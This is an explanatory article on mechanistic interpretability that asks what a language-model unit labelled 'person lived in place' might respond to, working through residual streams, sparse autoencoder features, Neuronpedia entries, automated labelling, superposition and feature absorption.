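# "Person lived in place": features for people, places and relations inside language models

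## What would it mean for part of a language model to respond to "person lived in place"?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues by passing numbers through a very large set of small components. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to find out what those components do, and much of their work produces labels. To label a component, a person or (often) another language model looks at the passages on which it responds most strongly and describes in a few words what they share. Some labels name one thing. For example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Other labels, such as "person lived in place", describe a sentence pattern with blanks in it.

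The label "person lived in place" could mean that part of the model responds to the word "lived". It could also mean that this part stores where famous people lived. There seems to be no study of residence alone, so most of the evidence comes from similar relations, such as birthplaces, company headquarters and the countries of landmarks.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). "Curie" may be one token or two, depending on the model. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it.

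At each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. It begins as a fixed entry for that token, and every layer of the model adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer as two additions:

x_mid = x + attention(x at this position and all earlier ones)

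x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current position's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

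An MLP component at the position of "Paris" can respond to "Marie Curie lived in Paris" only if attention has already carried information about Curie and about living into the residual stream at that position.

### Neurons and sparse features

A neuron is one component of an MLP layer. It has a read vector, w_in, and a write vector, w_out, and it does two things:

activation = g(w_in · x + b)

contribution to the stream = activation × w_out

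The dot product w_in · x measures how far the stream points in the direction of the neuron's read vector, b is a fixed offset, and g is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The read vector determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the write vector determines the effect of that activation (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*).

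A made-up example shows how a neuron could respond to a pattern rather than a single word. Suppose the stream at "Paris" can contain three pieces of information: a person came earlier, "lived in" came just before, and the present token is a place. Each adds 1 to the dot product when present. With an offset of −2.5, the neuron's activation is 0.5 when all three are present and zero when any is missing. A second neuron with an offset of −1.5 would have an activation of 1.5 for the full pattern and 0.5 for any two of the three, so it would also respond weakly to "Marie Curie flew to Paris". Someone who read only the strongest examples for each neuron would give both the same label.

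Many current models use a slightly more complicated neuron, called a gated neuron. It has two read vectors, and its activation is the product of two numbers, one from each. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied twelve models with such neurons, from families such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron adds its write vector to the stream in one context and subtracts it in another. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, reports that nearly half the components that carry a prediction in gated models have negative activations, so a label that covers only positive activations may leave out half of what a neuron does.

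Multiplying the write vector by the unembedding matrix ranks the vocabulary. The top-ranked words are the neuron's promoted tokens, the next words that it makes more likely. This works much better late in a model than early. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) measured how often a neuron's top promoted token in a 16-layer model was the word that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The rate was close to zero up to layer 10 and rose to 3.5 percent in the upper layers, which is low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected from a random guess.

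Single neurons often respond to a jumble. One neuron that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, possibly because the network packs in more concepts than it has neurons (superposition). Their remedy was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second and much simpler network that learns to rebuild the first one's inner state from a few ingredients at a time. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. Let x be the model's vector at one position. Then

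f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is a list of feature activations, many times longer than x. W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. Every active feature adds to the penalty, so most activations end up at zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen later variants, but the encoder and decoder remain the core of the method.

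A sparse feature is one entry of f. Like a neuron, it reads one direction (a row of W_enc) and writes one (a column of W_dec). Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token. The reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variation in the model's state, so the dictionaries may miss a good deal of it.

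Unlike neurons, sparse features come from an autoencoder that the language model never runs. Researchers fit it afterwards to recorded activations. As Bricken and colleagues point out, its features could in theory reflect regularities in the training text that play no part in how the network works. They checked by ablation, which means switching a feature off and seeing what the model then gets wrong. Without its feature for Arabic script, their small model became worse at predicting Arabic. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use "feature" for any direction an SAE learns, whether or not a person can make sense of it. Researchers still disagree about how well SAEs work, as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes. Where the difference between a neuron and a sparse feature does not matter, "unit" can refer to either.

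### Relations and templates

Researchers in this field write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Marie Curie, lived-in, Paris). *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) used such triples in an early test of what models know. The paper defined "know" by behaviour, so a model knows (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can supply the missing city in a sentence like "Dante was born in ___".

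A template is a sentence that expresses a fact, with its subject and object left blank. *WikiFactDiff* (2024) builds its templates this way ("The capital of ___ is ___"). A template feature for "___ lived in ___" is a unit that responds when any person and any place fill the blanks.

A template is one of many possible wordings of a relation, and a model does not treat them all alike. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) gives twenty templates for the birthplace relation, with the accuracy of one 13-billion-parameter model on each. The model was right 19.6 percent of the time with "[S] was born in", 11.0 percent with "The birthplace of [S] is", and 2.3 percent with "[S]'s starting point was". The last is such odd English that few texts would follow it with the name of a town, so its score is little evidence of what the model knows. But "The birthplace of [S] is" is ordinary English, and the model was still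 only a little over half as accurate with it as with "[S] was born in". Finding a unit tied to one wording is therefore quite different from finding one tied to the relation. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for units of the second kind, which are neurons that detect a relation in the text, independently of any particular person or thing, and guide what the model writes next.

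### Six claims behind one label

The table lists what "person lived in place" might mean, from the weakest claim to the strongest. Each row includes a sentence for which its claim and the claim in the row above make different predictions.

| The unit responds to ... | Test sentence | Prediction of the claim above | Prediction of this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "lived" | Marie Curie died in Paris. | active (for a unit that responds to any biography) | inactive |
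| the phrase "lived in" | Marie Curie lived through a war. | active | inactive |
| the filled pattern: person + "lived in" + place | Marie Curie lived in poverty. | active | inactive |
| the meaning "residence", in any wording | Marie Curie made her home in Paris. | inactive | active |
| the proposition that Marie Curie lived in Paris | Marie Curie lived in Warsaw and Henri Becquerel lived in Paris. | active | inactive |
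| the learned fact that Marie Curie lived in Paris | Marie Curie's home city was ... | inactive, since the text has not named Paris | active, and promotes "Paris" |

"Strongest" here refers to how much the model must have worked out. The claims are not strictly nested, because a residence unit responds to more sentences than a template unit and a proposition unit responds to fewer.

The simple readings at the top are plausible because units like that exist. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found features that are active on a single token, apparently at every occurrence. They also found over a hundred features in one dictionary for the word "the" in different kinds of text, and one that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". A unit for "lived in" would be similar to these. Its strongest examples would look just like those of a true template feature, because biographies and obituaries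 often say where people lived.

Parts of a model can also respond to a meaning across different wordings. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to describe the 25 sentence openings that most activated each of 160 neurons. For one neuron in layer 10, the annotator wrote "a 'part of' relation", and the examples included someone "named as one of the team", a man who was "a part of the Indian delegation" and a film "among the top ten" in a list. These examples share no phrase. Many of the features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in several languages, and some even respond to it in images, although they fitted their dictionaries to text alone. A unit for residence in general is therefore plausible, but this is still an inference from other cases.

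Representing a proposition poses a different kind of problem, because a unit's activation is a single number and cannot specify both who and where. A unit that responds equally to every person and every place can at most signal that somebody lived somewhere. To represent that Curie and Becquerel both lived in Paris, or that only one of them did, the model needs either a separate unit for every pair or some way of tying each person to the right place, usually called binding. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) faced the same problem with jobs in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. They wanted to read WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from the model's activations on "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Finding "Greg" and "nurse" there was not enough; they also had to find what linked Greg to nurse rather than physicist. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial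 Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar distinction from a philosophical perspective, treating a log of active features, or even active concepts, as only a potential step towards a log of the model's thoughts.

The learned fact differs from the proposition in where the information comes from. If the text introduces an invented Tom Arkwell and says that he lived in Paris, a model can take in the proposition, but training has given it nothing about him to recall. Factual recall means producing what training supplied and the present text does not state. Petroni and colleagues' test shows whether a whole model can do this, but it does not show that one particular unit holds the fact. A template feature seems a poor candidate for such a unit because, by definition, it responds regardless of which person fills the blank.

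Activation varies in strength, although the table treats it as on or off. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues' feature for Arabic script was active. That share was 25 percent where the feature's activation was barely above zero and 98 percent where it was strongest. A unit's specificity, meaning how far it responds to the pattern in its label and to nothing simpler or broader, therefore depends on how strong a response we count. Sensitivity is a separate measure of how reliably the unit responds when the pattern is present. The Arabic feature missed several instances of the prefix "al-", and another feature was active in exactly those places.

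### Why the position of the response matters

These models read from left to right. In the formula that Ferrando and colleagues give for attention, position i draws only on positions up to i. Everything inside the model at the word "in" is therefore the same for "Marie Curie lived in Paris" and "Marie Curie lived in poverty", so no unit can distinguish the two sentences at that point. A unit whose response peaks at "in" can detect a person and "lived in", but it can only predict that a place will follow.

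People who label units tend to overlook this because they see the whole sentence. The constraint is specific to this type of model. BERT, which did best in Petroni and colleagues' tests, learns to fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it, so at "in" it can use a city that comes later.

The same unit often both recognises a pattern in the text and promotes a likely next token. Geva and colleagues introduce their account with a neuron whose read vector responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and whose write vector promotes the token "while". In larger models, different units can do these two jobs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found one group of features for the concept of a capital and another,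 which they named "say a capital", that pushes the output towards the name of one. Suppressing the first group weakened the second, and suppressing the second led the model to complete the sentence with something that was not a capital.

Anticipation can also be specific. When the same model wrote rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", active at the line break before the model began the line, in about half the poems they examined. Similarly, a unit active at "in" after "Marie Curie lived" might promote place names in general or "Paris" in particular. Promoting place names requires only information about how such sentences usually continue, but to promote "Paris" the model must draw on what it learned about Curie.

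### "Marie Curie lived in Paris", token by token

Assume for simplicity that each word is one token.

At "Marie", the model has only a first name and perhaps a likely surname, so none of the six claims predicts a response.

At "Curie", attention can bring in "Marie" from the previous position, and the stream can start to represent a particular person. Gerstner and Schütze found that many neurons in the early and middle layers write roughly the same direction that they read, and they suggest that these neurons help fill out the representation of a concept, an early step in recalling facts. The stream could therefore contain something connected with Paris before any mention of living somewhere. A unit that responded at this position would be responding to Curie rather than to a template.

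A unit that responds to the word "lived" activates at that token, but a unit that responds to the whole phrase "person lived in place" can activate only at a later one. This is because the token after "lived" could just as easily be "through", "to" or "alone" as "in".

The phrase is complete at "in". A unit that anticipates a place would also act at this word, because the model predicts the next word there. Place names among the tokens the unit promotes would be evidence that it anticipates a place, but not that a place must come next, since "poverty", "fear" or "exile" could also follow.

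"Paris" is the first position at which a unit can recognise the whole pattern. By this point, attention must have brought in the person and the phrase, and it must also have linked Curie to the city if the model is to represent that she in particular lived there. A unit that recognises the pattern here is too late to help predict "Paris". If it directly affects the next word, it will do so by promoting tokens that tend to follow a statement of residence, perhaps "until", "with" or a comma, so its promoted tokens probably won't be a list of cities. The model may also represent the wrong Paris at this position. If the next two tokens are a comma and "Texas", the pattern still holds, but the model computed the stream at "Paris" before they appeared and won't go back to correct it.

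## What do catalogued examples show, and how far can their labels be trusted?

Neuronpedia is a public website that catalogues the neurons and sparse features of open language models, with one entry per unit. A few entries have labels very close to "person lived in place". An entry usually lists one or two labels, the ten tokens the unit promotes most, the ten it suppresses most, and the unit's activation density, the share of tokens on which it is active.

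Some entries also show texts that activated the unit, and these are the best evidence of what it responds to. Of fifteen entries about residence or birthplace, from four models, only one shows such texts. The other fourteen are marked "No Known Activations", so a reader can judge them only by their labels, promoted tokens and density.

### Promoted tokens and density

As with a neuron, a sparse feature's promoted tokens come from multiplying its write direction, d, by the unembedding matrix, W_U:

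token scores = W_U d

The result is one number per token, the amount that one unit of activation adds to the model's score for that token if no later layer reacts to the feature. The calculation needs only the weights and no text. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, warn against reading too much into these numbers, because later layers do react to the feature.

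In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They forced features to be active after a hundred neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded which 25 tokens rose most in the model's ranking. In GPT-2 small, only 12.6 percent of those tokens (about three in 25) were also among the top 25 from the calculation. In three newer models the figure was 6 to 8 percent. This is far above chance, since GPT-2 chooses among some 50,000 tokens, but most of the tokens a feature raises most are missing from the calculated list. The overlap was smallest in early layers, which are followed by the most computation. A coherent list is therefore a useful clue to what a feature does, but a feature whose list looks meaningless may still affect the model's output.

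Promoted tokens are also poor evidence of what activates a feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that mainly capture patterns in the input from those that mainly influence the output. When Bloom and Lin searched for features that promote boys' names, their statistical test picked out one that often seemed to activate on punctuation after "he" or "his".

Density is easier to define, but the same density can be high in one dictionary and low in another. Joseph Bloom trained the GPT-2 small dictionaries on Neuronpedia and described them in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each has about 25,000 features. On average, 12 are active per token at layer 0 and 57 at layer 7, so an average feature is active on about 0.05 percent of tokens at layer 0 and 0.23 percent at layer 7.

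### How a language model writes and scores a label

Most of the labels come from a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They collected the text excerpts that activated a neuron most, listed each excerpt's tokens with an activation from 0 to 10 beside each one, and prompted GPT-4 to describe what the neuron responds to. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* adapts the method to work with many labelling models, whose labels can disagree badly. For one feature of the model Gemma-2B, the label from GPT-4o mini was "economic agreements or negotiations", while the label from GPT-4o was "names of places or locations".

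Bills and colleagues scored each label by giving it to a language model, called the simulator, along with a new text but not the real activations. The simulator predicts the activation at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, with 1 for a perfect match.

A made-up feature that is active only on the word "lived" would have activations of 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 on the text "She lived in Paris until 1920", with one token per word. Given the label "the word 'lived'", a good simulator predicts exactly these values and the score is 1. Given the label "places where people have lived", it might mark only "Paris", which scores −0.2, or both "lived" and "Paris", which scores 0.63. A vague label can therefore score quite well even when half of the tokens it picks out are wrong.

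Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. OpenAI's summary of the work gives over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or about one in 300, and concedes that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. The average was 0.151, according to Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, who then improved the method at Transluce, a research organisation. They labelled 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and made three main changes:

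- They marked the active tokens in the running text, which is easier to read than a column of numbers.
- They had the labelling model propose 25 labels for each neuron and kept the one with the best score.
- They trained a small model specially to be the simulator, which made it cheap to score so many labels.

On 100 neurons, their labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's labels. With a simulator that had no special training, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. The ranking stayed the same, but the absolute scores depend a good deal on the simulator.

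Trying many labels helps because a plausible first guess can be wrong. For one neuron in the last layer, the candidate labels included "mentions of stability, reliability", which scored 0.08, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The neuron was responding to spelling, but a reader of its top examples could easily have concluded that it responded to the idea of stability.

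Simulation is worse at catching labels that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" scores well because it covers every case in which the feature is active, even though it also covers many in which the feature is inactive. To penalise such labels, Choi and colleagues add five random texts to the twenty top examples. But at about 65 tokens each, the five texts total only about 325 tokens. A word that makes up 0.015 percent of text, roughly the density of the GPT-2 feature for "lived" described below, would appear in about one in twenty such sets of five. With so few near misses, the labels "lived" and "lived in a place" would get almost the same score.

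The early labels have done poorly on stricter tests. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked whether GPT-2 neurons were active on all the texts their labels covered and no others. Even the labels to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also describes automatic labels for sparse features as overly broad.

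One label may also not be enough for a neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a first description into separate conditions, groups similar ones together and then refines each group against the neuron's activations. In the layers studied, this gave 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Transluce's method had described neuron 12085 in layer 5 as responding to names of certain American cities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. *NeuronScope* gives it three meanings: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any populated place in the world. Each includes the one before it, so they look more like three guesses at how specific the neuron is than three separate meanings. With the label "person lived in place", it is also hard to tell how specific the feature is.

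More recent methods let the labelling model experiment. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026), for instance, language-model agents form a hypothesis about a feature, test it on new sentences and revise it. The Neuronpedia labels below come from models that saw a fixed set of examples and could not test other phrases, such as "lived in poverty".

### "Lived" and "live in" in GPT-2 small

The table lists seven sparse features of GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model from 2019. The features come from Neuronpedia, and their labels are shortened here. For entries that list the labelling models, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the first label and the later GPT-4o mini wrote the second.

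| Layer | Feature | First label | Second label | Some promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4007 | places or periods where people have lived | the concept of living or residence | lived, resided, survived, died |
| 0 | 2929 | individuals residing or located in specific places | the concept of residence | reside, resides, roam |
| 2 | a "reside" feature | words related to location | the word "reside" and its variations | resides, RTX, housed |
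| 3 | a "lived" feature | where people live or resided | the word "lived" | lihood, Wage, living |
| 5 | 3960 | locations where people live | the phrase "live in" | accordance, lieu, France, exile |
| 6 | 8264 | locations where the speaker lives | the phrase "living in" | accordance, Denmark, 2050 |
| 7 | 1301 | specific locations or regions | "live in" followed by a place or state | accordance, Denmark, harmony, tents |

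Feature 4007 cannot be a template feature, although its label sounds the most like one, because its dictionary reads the residual stream before the first layer. At that point the stream at each position contains only the model's fixed vectors for the token and for its position in the text. No attention has taken place, so no information about Marie Curie or about living can have reached "Paris", and the feature can respond only to single tokens.

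The promoted tokens suggest which tokens activate the feature. At layer 0 they have to be read differently, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score tokens at the end. Multiplying by W_U therefore compares the feature's direction with each token's starting vector, and a high score means the two point in similar directions. The list mostly shows the tokens that the feature represents, not the ones that come next. "Lived" scores highest at 3.47, followed by "resided" at 2.09, with "survived" and "died" further down. The direction a feature reads can differ a little from the one it writes, so the list may not match its activating tokens exactly. Still, this looks like a feature for the word "lived", with some overlap with related verbs, and it belongs at the bottom of the ladder of claims. The labelling model was presumably given sentences about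 people and places that contained "lived", and described the sentences rather than the word.

Feature 2929 is similar, with "reside", "resides" and "resided" all above 3. GPT-2 therefore has separate features at this layer for two ways of expressing residence, as one would expect if the features follow vocabulary more than meaning.

From layer 2 on, attention has already run, so context could matter. But the second labels still name a word or phrase where the first labels describe a meaning. At layer 3, even the promoted tokens seem to reflect spelling, since "lihood" and "lier" could complete "livelihood" and "livelier".

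At layers 5 to 7 the promoted tokens change character. "Accordance", "spite", "lieu" and "conjunction" have nothing to do with where anyone lives, but all of them commonly follow "in". The fragment "ordinate" even completes "inordinate". Features 3960, 8264 and 1301 are therefore probably active at the word "in", before the model has read the place. If so, the words "followed by a place or state" in the label for feature 1301 describe text that the feature could not have taken into account. Labelling models can overlook this as easily as people do. (In *NeuronScope*, the instructions to the labelling model include an explicit reminder.)

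The same lists contain some evidence that "live" matters as well as "in". "Tents" and "exile" are much more natural after "live in" than after "in" alone, and perhaps "Denmark" and "Copenhagen" are too. These features fit the second claim on the ladder, that they respond to the phrase, and they also help somewhat to predict what people live in. The entries don't indicate that the subject has to be a person. A sentence such as "Many bacteria live in soil" would test this.

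All three features also have "accordance", "ordinate", "spite" and "Denmark" among their top ten promoted tokens, and they share five suppressed tokens. They may be one direction that the residual stream carries forward and that three separately trained dictionaries each found. If so, it is odd that one label names "live in" and another names "living in". Either the features depend on the form of the verb, or the labelling model happened to see different examples.

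Neuronpedia labels a second layer-7 feature, 816, "locations where people live or stay". The tokens it promotes include "premises", "situated", "overlooking", "precinct" and "raided". The label is plausible, but a reader who saw only these tokens would guess that the feature concerns buildings, whether or not anyone lives in them.

### Birthplaces and a "Campbell resident"

Only feature 1434 at layer 5 has activating texts. Its labels on Neuronpedia are "words related to birthplaces" and "phrases that indicate a person's place of birth", and at first sight the texts match them. The strongest is "Canadian-born Bank of England governor Mark Carney", with an activation of 37. The next 21 are of the same type, such as "Somali-born", "London-born" and "Swiss-born", with activations of at least 30.

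The surname "Freeborn" is just below them, at 29.7. "Inborn preferences" reaches 26.7, and "ironborn", from a fantasy series, reaches 24.6. A real statement of birthplace, "Born in Cincinnati's Christ Hospital", reaches only 17.4. The feature responds to the letters "born" when they come directly after a hyphen or inside a longer word, and most strongly when a nationality or place comes before the hyphen. It responds only faintly to other ways of giving someone's origin, such as "Swiss-educated" (5.0) and "native" in "Gavle, Sweden native" (3.8).

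The word order also rules out the filled pattern. The feature activates on "born" in "Canadian-born Bank of England governor Mark Carney", before the model has reached Carney's name. Its activation is still 27.9 in "Popole Misenga (born 25 February 1992)", which names the person first but gives a date and no place. The strongest examples also include "foreign-born" and "Jewish-born", neither of which names a place. The feature responds to a piece of wording, but someone who read only the top twenty examples would have had little reason to doubt the label.

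Neuronpedia's entry for feature 5278, at layer 6, has almost the same labels as the entry for feature 1434, but no texts. The two features share six of their ten promoted tokens (mostly word endings such as "ness" and "lings") and eight of their ten suppressed ones. Feature 5278 is probably the next layer's version of feature 1434. If so, its active token would be "born", and its label, "proper nouns indicating a person's birthplace", is wrong.

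One Neuronpedia entry has a user-written label that explicitly describes a template. According to this label, neuron 2167 of layer 6 responds to the noun in a description that puts a place before a noun, such as "resident" in "Campbell resident David D'Amico". GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same neuron "names and titles related to people in various fields". The user's label is far more informative because it specifies the active token, the pattern around it and an example, so anyone could test it on "Campbell mayor" or "hospital resident". If it is right, the neuron has one open slot for a place and another for a noun, which makes it more abstract than anything in the table above. It would also be broader than residence, since a Campbell mayor or lawyer fits the pattern too. The neuron could not be responding to the person, because the name comes after the noun. The entry has no score for either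 label, so it doesn't show which fits better.

### Larger models

Two features at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model from Google, correspond to different parts of the template. Feature 15860 has a Neuronpedia label, written by Claude Haiku 4.5, that ends with "where people currently live or have lived". Its promoted tokens are words for residence, not places: "resident", "residing", "residence", "living" and "residente", the Spanish for "resident". The labels for feature 12384 mention birthplaces, residence and origins, and its promoted tokens on Neuronpedia are nearly all places, including California, Florida, Colorado, Chicago, Texas and Vancouver.

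Of the fifteen features, 15860 comes closest to supporting the claim that a unit represents residence in any wording, because its promoted tokens include several words across two languages. Those tokens are evidence only about the feature's output. A unit that represents residence should also be active when someone "made her home in Paris", which can't be checked here without texts. The feature's density is 0.485 percent, or about one token in 200. This is below the dictionary's average of 0.7 percent (about 114 of its 16,384 features are active at each token), although it seems high for a single relation.

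Feature 12384 seems to predict that a place comes next in a biography, perhaps after "born in" as much as after "lived in", but there is no sign that it represents which place. The scores come from the weights alone, so they are the same whether the text is about Marie Curie or Barack Obama, and a feature that always favours California cannot by itself supply the right answer for either. The same limit applies to every entry here, so none can support the two strongest claims on the ladder, that a unit represents one person's residence as stated in the text or retrieves it from what the model learned in training. Both claims depend on how the unit's response changes from person to person.

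Neuronpedia has two conflicting labels for feature 70684, at layer 22 of the larger Gemma-2-27B. One is "places lived and moved to" and the other is "common biographical life-event verbs", with "born", "moved", "lived" and "attended" as examples. The first comes from the *np_acts-logits-general* method, which gives the labelling model 24 tokens around the feature's peak activation and the ten tokens the feature promotes most. If the peak is on the verb, the places come after it, and the labelling model could have mistaken them for what the feature responds to, much as with feature 1301.

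The promoted tokens don't settle the question, because "of" and "and" lead the list, followed by fragments in several scripts. The feature's density of 0.008 percent suggests that the second label is too broad. This is about half the density of GPT-2's feature for "lived" alone, although a feature for four common verbs should be active more often than a feature for one. The two figures come from different collections of text, so the comparison is rough, but the feature probably responds to those verbs only in some narrower setting, such as a particular style of biography.

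Neuronpedia gives feature 29236, at layer 12 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a single label, "locations where individuals reside". Of the ten tokens the feature promotes, only "whereabouts" is related to that label. The highest score is 0.15 and the lowest is −0.16, a near symmetry that a random direction would produce. The feature may well affect what the model writes, since nineteen more layers could still use it. But the label would fit a feature for place names, for the phrase "live in" or for the whole "person lived in place" template, and nothing else in the entry favours one of these over the others.

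## Are such features found in single neurons or in learned sparse dictionaries?

Fourteen of the fifteen catalogue entries on residence and birthplace are sparse features, and one is a neuron. This probably reflects what researchers chose to study more than where such units occur. From 2023 on, many researchers preferred dictionaries because single neurons seemed too muddled to label. In 2026 several groups argued that neurons should be reconsidered. The choice matters for a label like "person lived in place" because how a dictionary divides up a relation can depend on its size and training settings as well as on the language model.

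### Why researchers left neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The most famous example, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked no easier to interpret at first. Cammarata notes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that when Bricken and colleagues rated how well a person could explain the neurons in their one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

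The leading explanation was superposition, in which each concept has its own combination of neurons rather than a neuron to itself. As a made-up example, take two gated neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and three relations:

lived in = (0, 1)

born in = (−0.87, −0.5)

worked in = (0.87, −0.5)

These directions are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. If a text includes only where someone lived, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so a later layer gets the right answer. If the text also includes where the person was born, the two vectors add up to (−0.87, 0.5), and the readings for both relations are only 0.5. With all three relations present, the sum is zero and the information is lost. The arrangement works only when few of the concepts occur together, although real models have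 thousands of neurons and so have much more room for directions that barely interfere. Neither of the two neurons has a sensible label. A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover the three directions from the two neurons' activations.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation of the polysemanticity observed in neurons. Concepts could also have perfectly separate directions that don't line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues found another possibility by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

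They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with a different next token. If the neuron is active in just one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is active in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69. A neuron could therefore respond to both "lived in" and something unrelated just because that lowers the model's loss.

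### How a dictionary splits a relation

A dictionary's features are often easier to label than neurons, but researchers choose the number of features before training. In a larger dictionary, one feature often becomes several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the model Gemma-2-2B. It had separate features for tokens that start with "l" and tokens that start with "L", instead of one feature for both.

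In a hypothetical example, a small dictionary might have one feature for "lived in" plus a place. A larger one might have separate features for living in a city and living in a country, and a still larger one might have "lived in Paris" and "lived in New York". Someone who found only the city feature could label it "person lived in place" and then be puzzled that it doesn't activate on "Marie Curie lived in France". Nobody seems to have followed a residence feature through dictionaries of different sizes.

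Among the catalogued Gemma features, feature 15860 looks broad and feature 70684 looks narrow. Feature 70684 comes from a larger dictionary and is active on about a sixtieth as many tokens. But the two features come from different models, so this isn't evidence that one feature split.

Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with a simple classifier. They first give it only the best feature for a concept, then the best two, and so on. They score it by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the true cases with few false alarms. If adding a feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count a split. The same method would show whether a "city" feature and a "country" feature together identify statements of residence much better than either alone.

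### How a general feature can miss "Paris"

Splitting can be harmless if the pieces are easy to recognise. Chanin and colleagues also found a worse version, which they named feature absorption. A general feature appears intact but is inactive in some cases it should cover, because a narrower feature activates instead.

The main example is a feature for tokens that start with S, from layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. It has an F1 of 0.81 and is active on most such tokens, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" is active instead. Its write direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's does, but it is about five times as active, so the two features add similar amounts of "starts with S" to the model's state.

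To see whether this affected the model's answers, they asked it for the first letter of "short" while switching off one feature at a time. Switching off the "short" feature impaired the answer far more than switching off any other. When they removed the "starts with S" part from that feature and repeated the test, most of this effect disappeared.

The cause is the penalty on activations, as a residence example shows. (The numbers are again illustrative.) Let p be a direction of length 1 for "a person lived in some place", and let c be a perpendicular direction, also of length 1, for whatever is particular to living in Paris. At the last word of "Marie Curie lived in Paris", the stream contains p + c. A dictionary can rebuild this in two ways:

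general feature × 1 + Paris feature × 1, with a penalty of 2

combined feature × 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41

The combined feature writes in the direction (p + c)/√2, so an activation of √2, about 1.41, gives exactly p + c. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the one using the combined feature has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The general template feature is still active for people who lived in Warsaw or Leeds, but not for people who lived in Paris. A researcher who tested only Marie Curie in Paris would wrongly conclude that the dictionary has no template feature.

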